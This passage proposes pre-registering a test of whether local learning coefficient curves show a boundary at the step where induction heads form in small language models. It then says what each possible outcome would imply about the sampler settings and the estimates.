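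The researchers should fix the predicted boundary before they run the sampler. They could base it on the step at which the model's loss on the second copy of a repeated random sequence falls fastest, because only copying from context can lower that loss. The prediction would be that the narrow LLC curve has a boundary within a quarter of a doubling of this step in each of the three runs and none there in the comparison run. Specifying in advance which boundary should match makes a coincidental match less likely. With four boundaries spread over the 8.3 doublings, an event placed at random would land that close to one of them 24% of the time, but that close to a single boundary named in advance only 6% of the time.

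If a boundary appears before step 2,000 in both the narrow and the wide chains, the published curves start too late to show it. A boundary that appears only in the narrow chains would point to the sampler settings. If the whole-model curve stays smooth while the curves for individual components change abruptly at different times, overlapping transitions are the better explanation. If induction heads form without a visible change in either the whole-model or component curves, LLC estimates at these settings cannot date even the best-known structural change in language models of this size.
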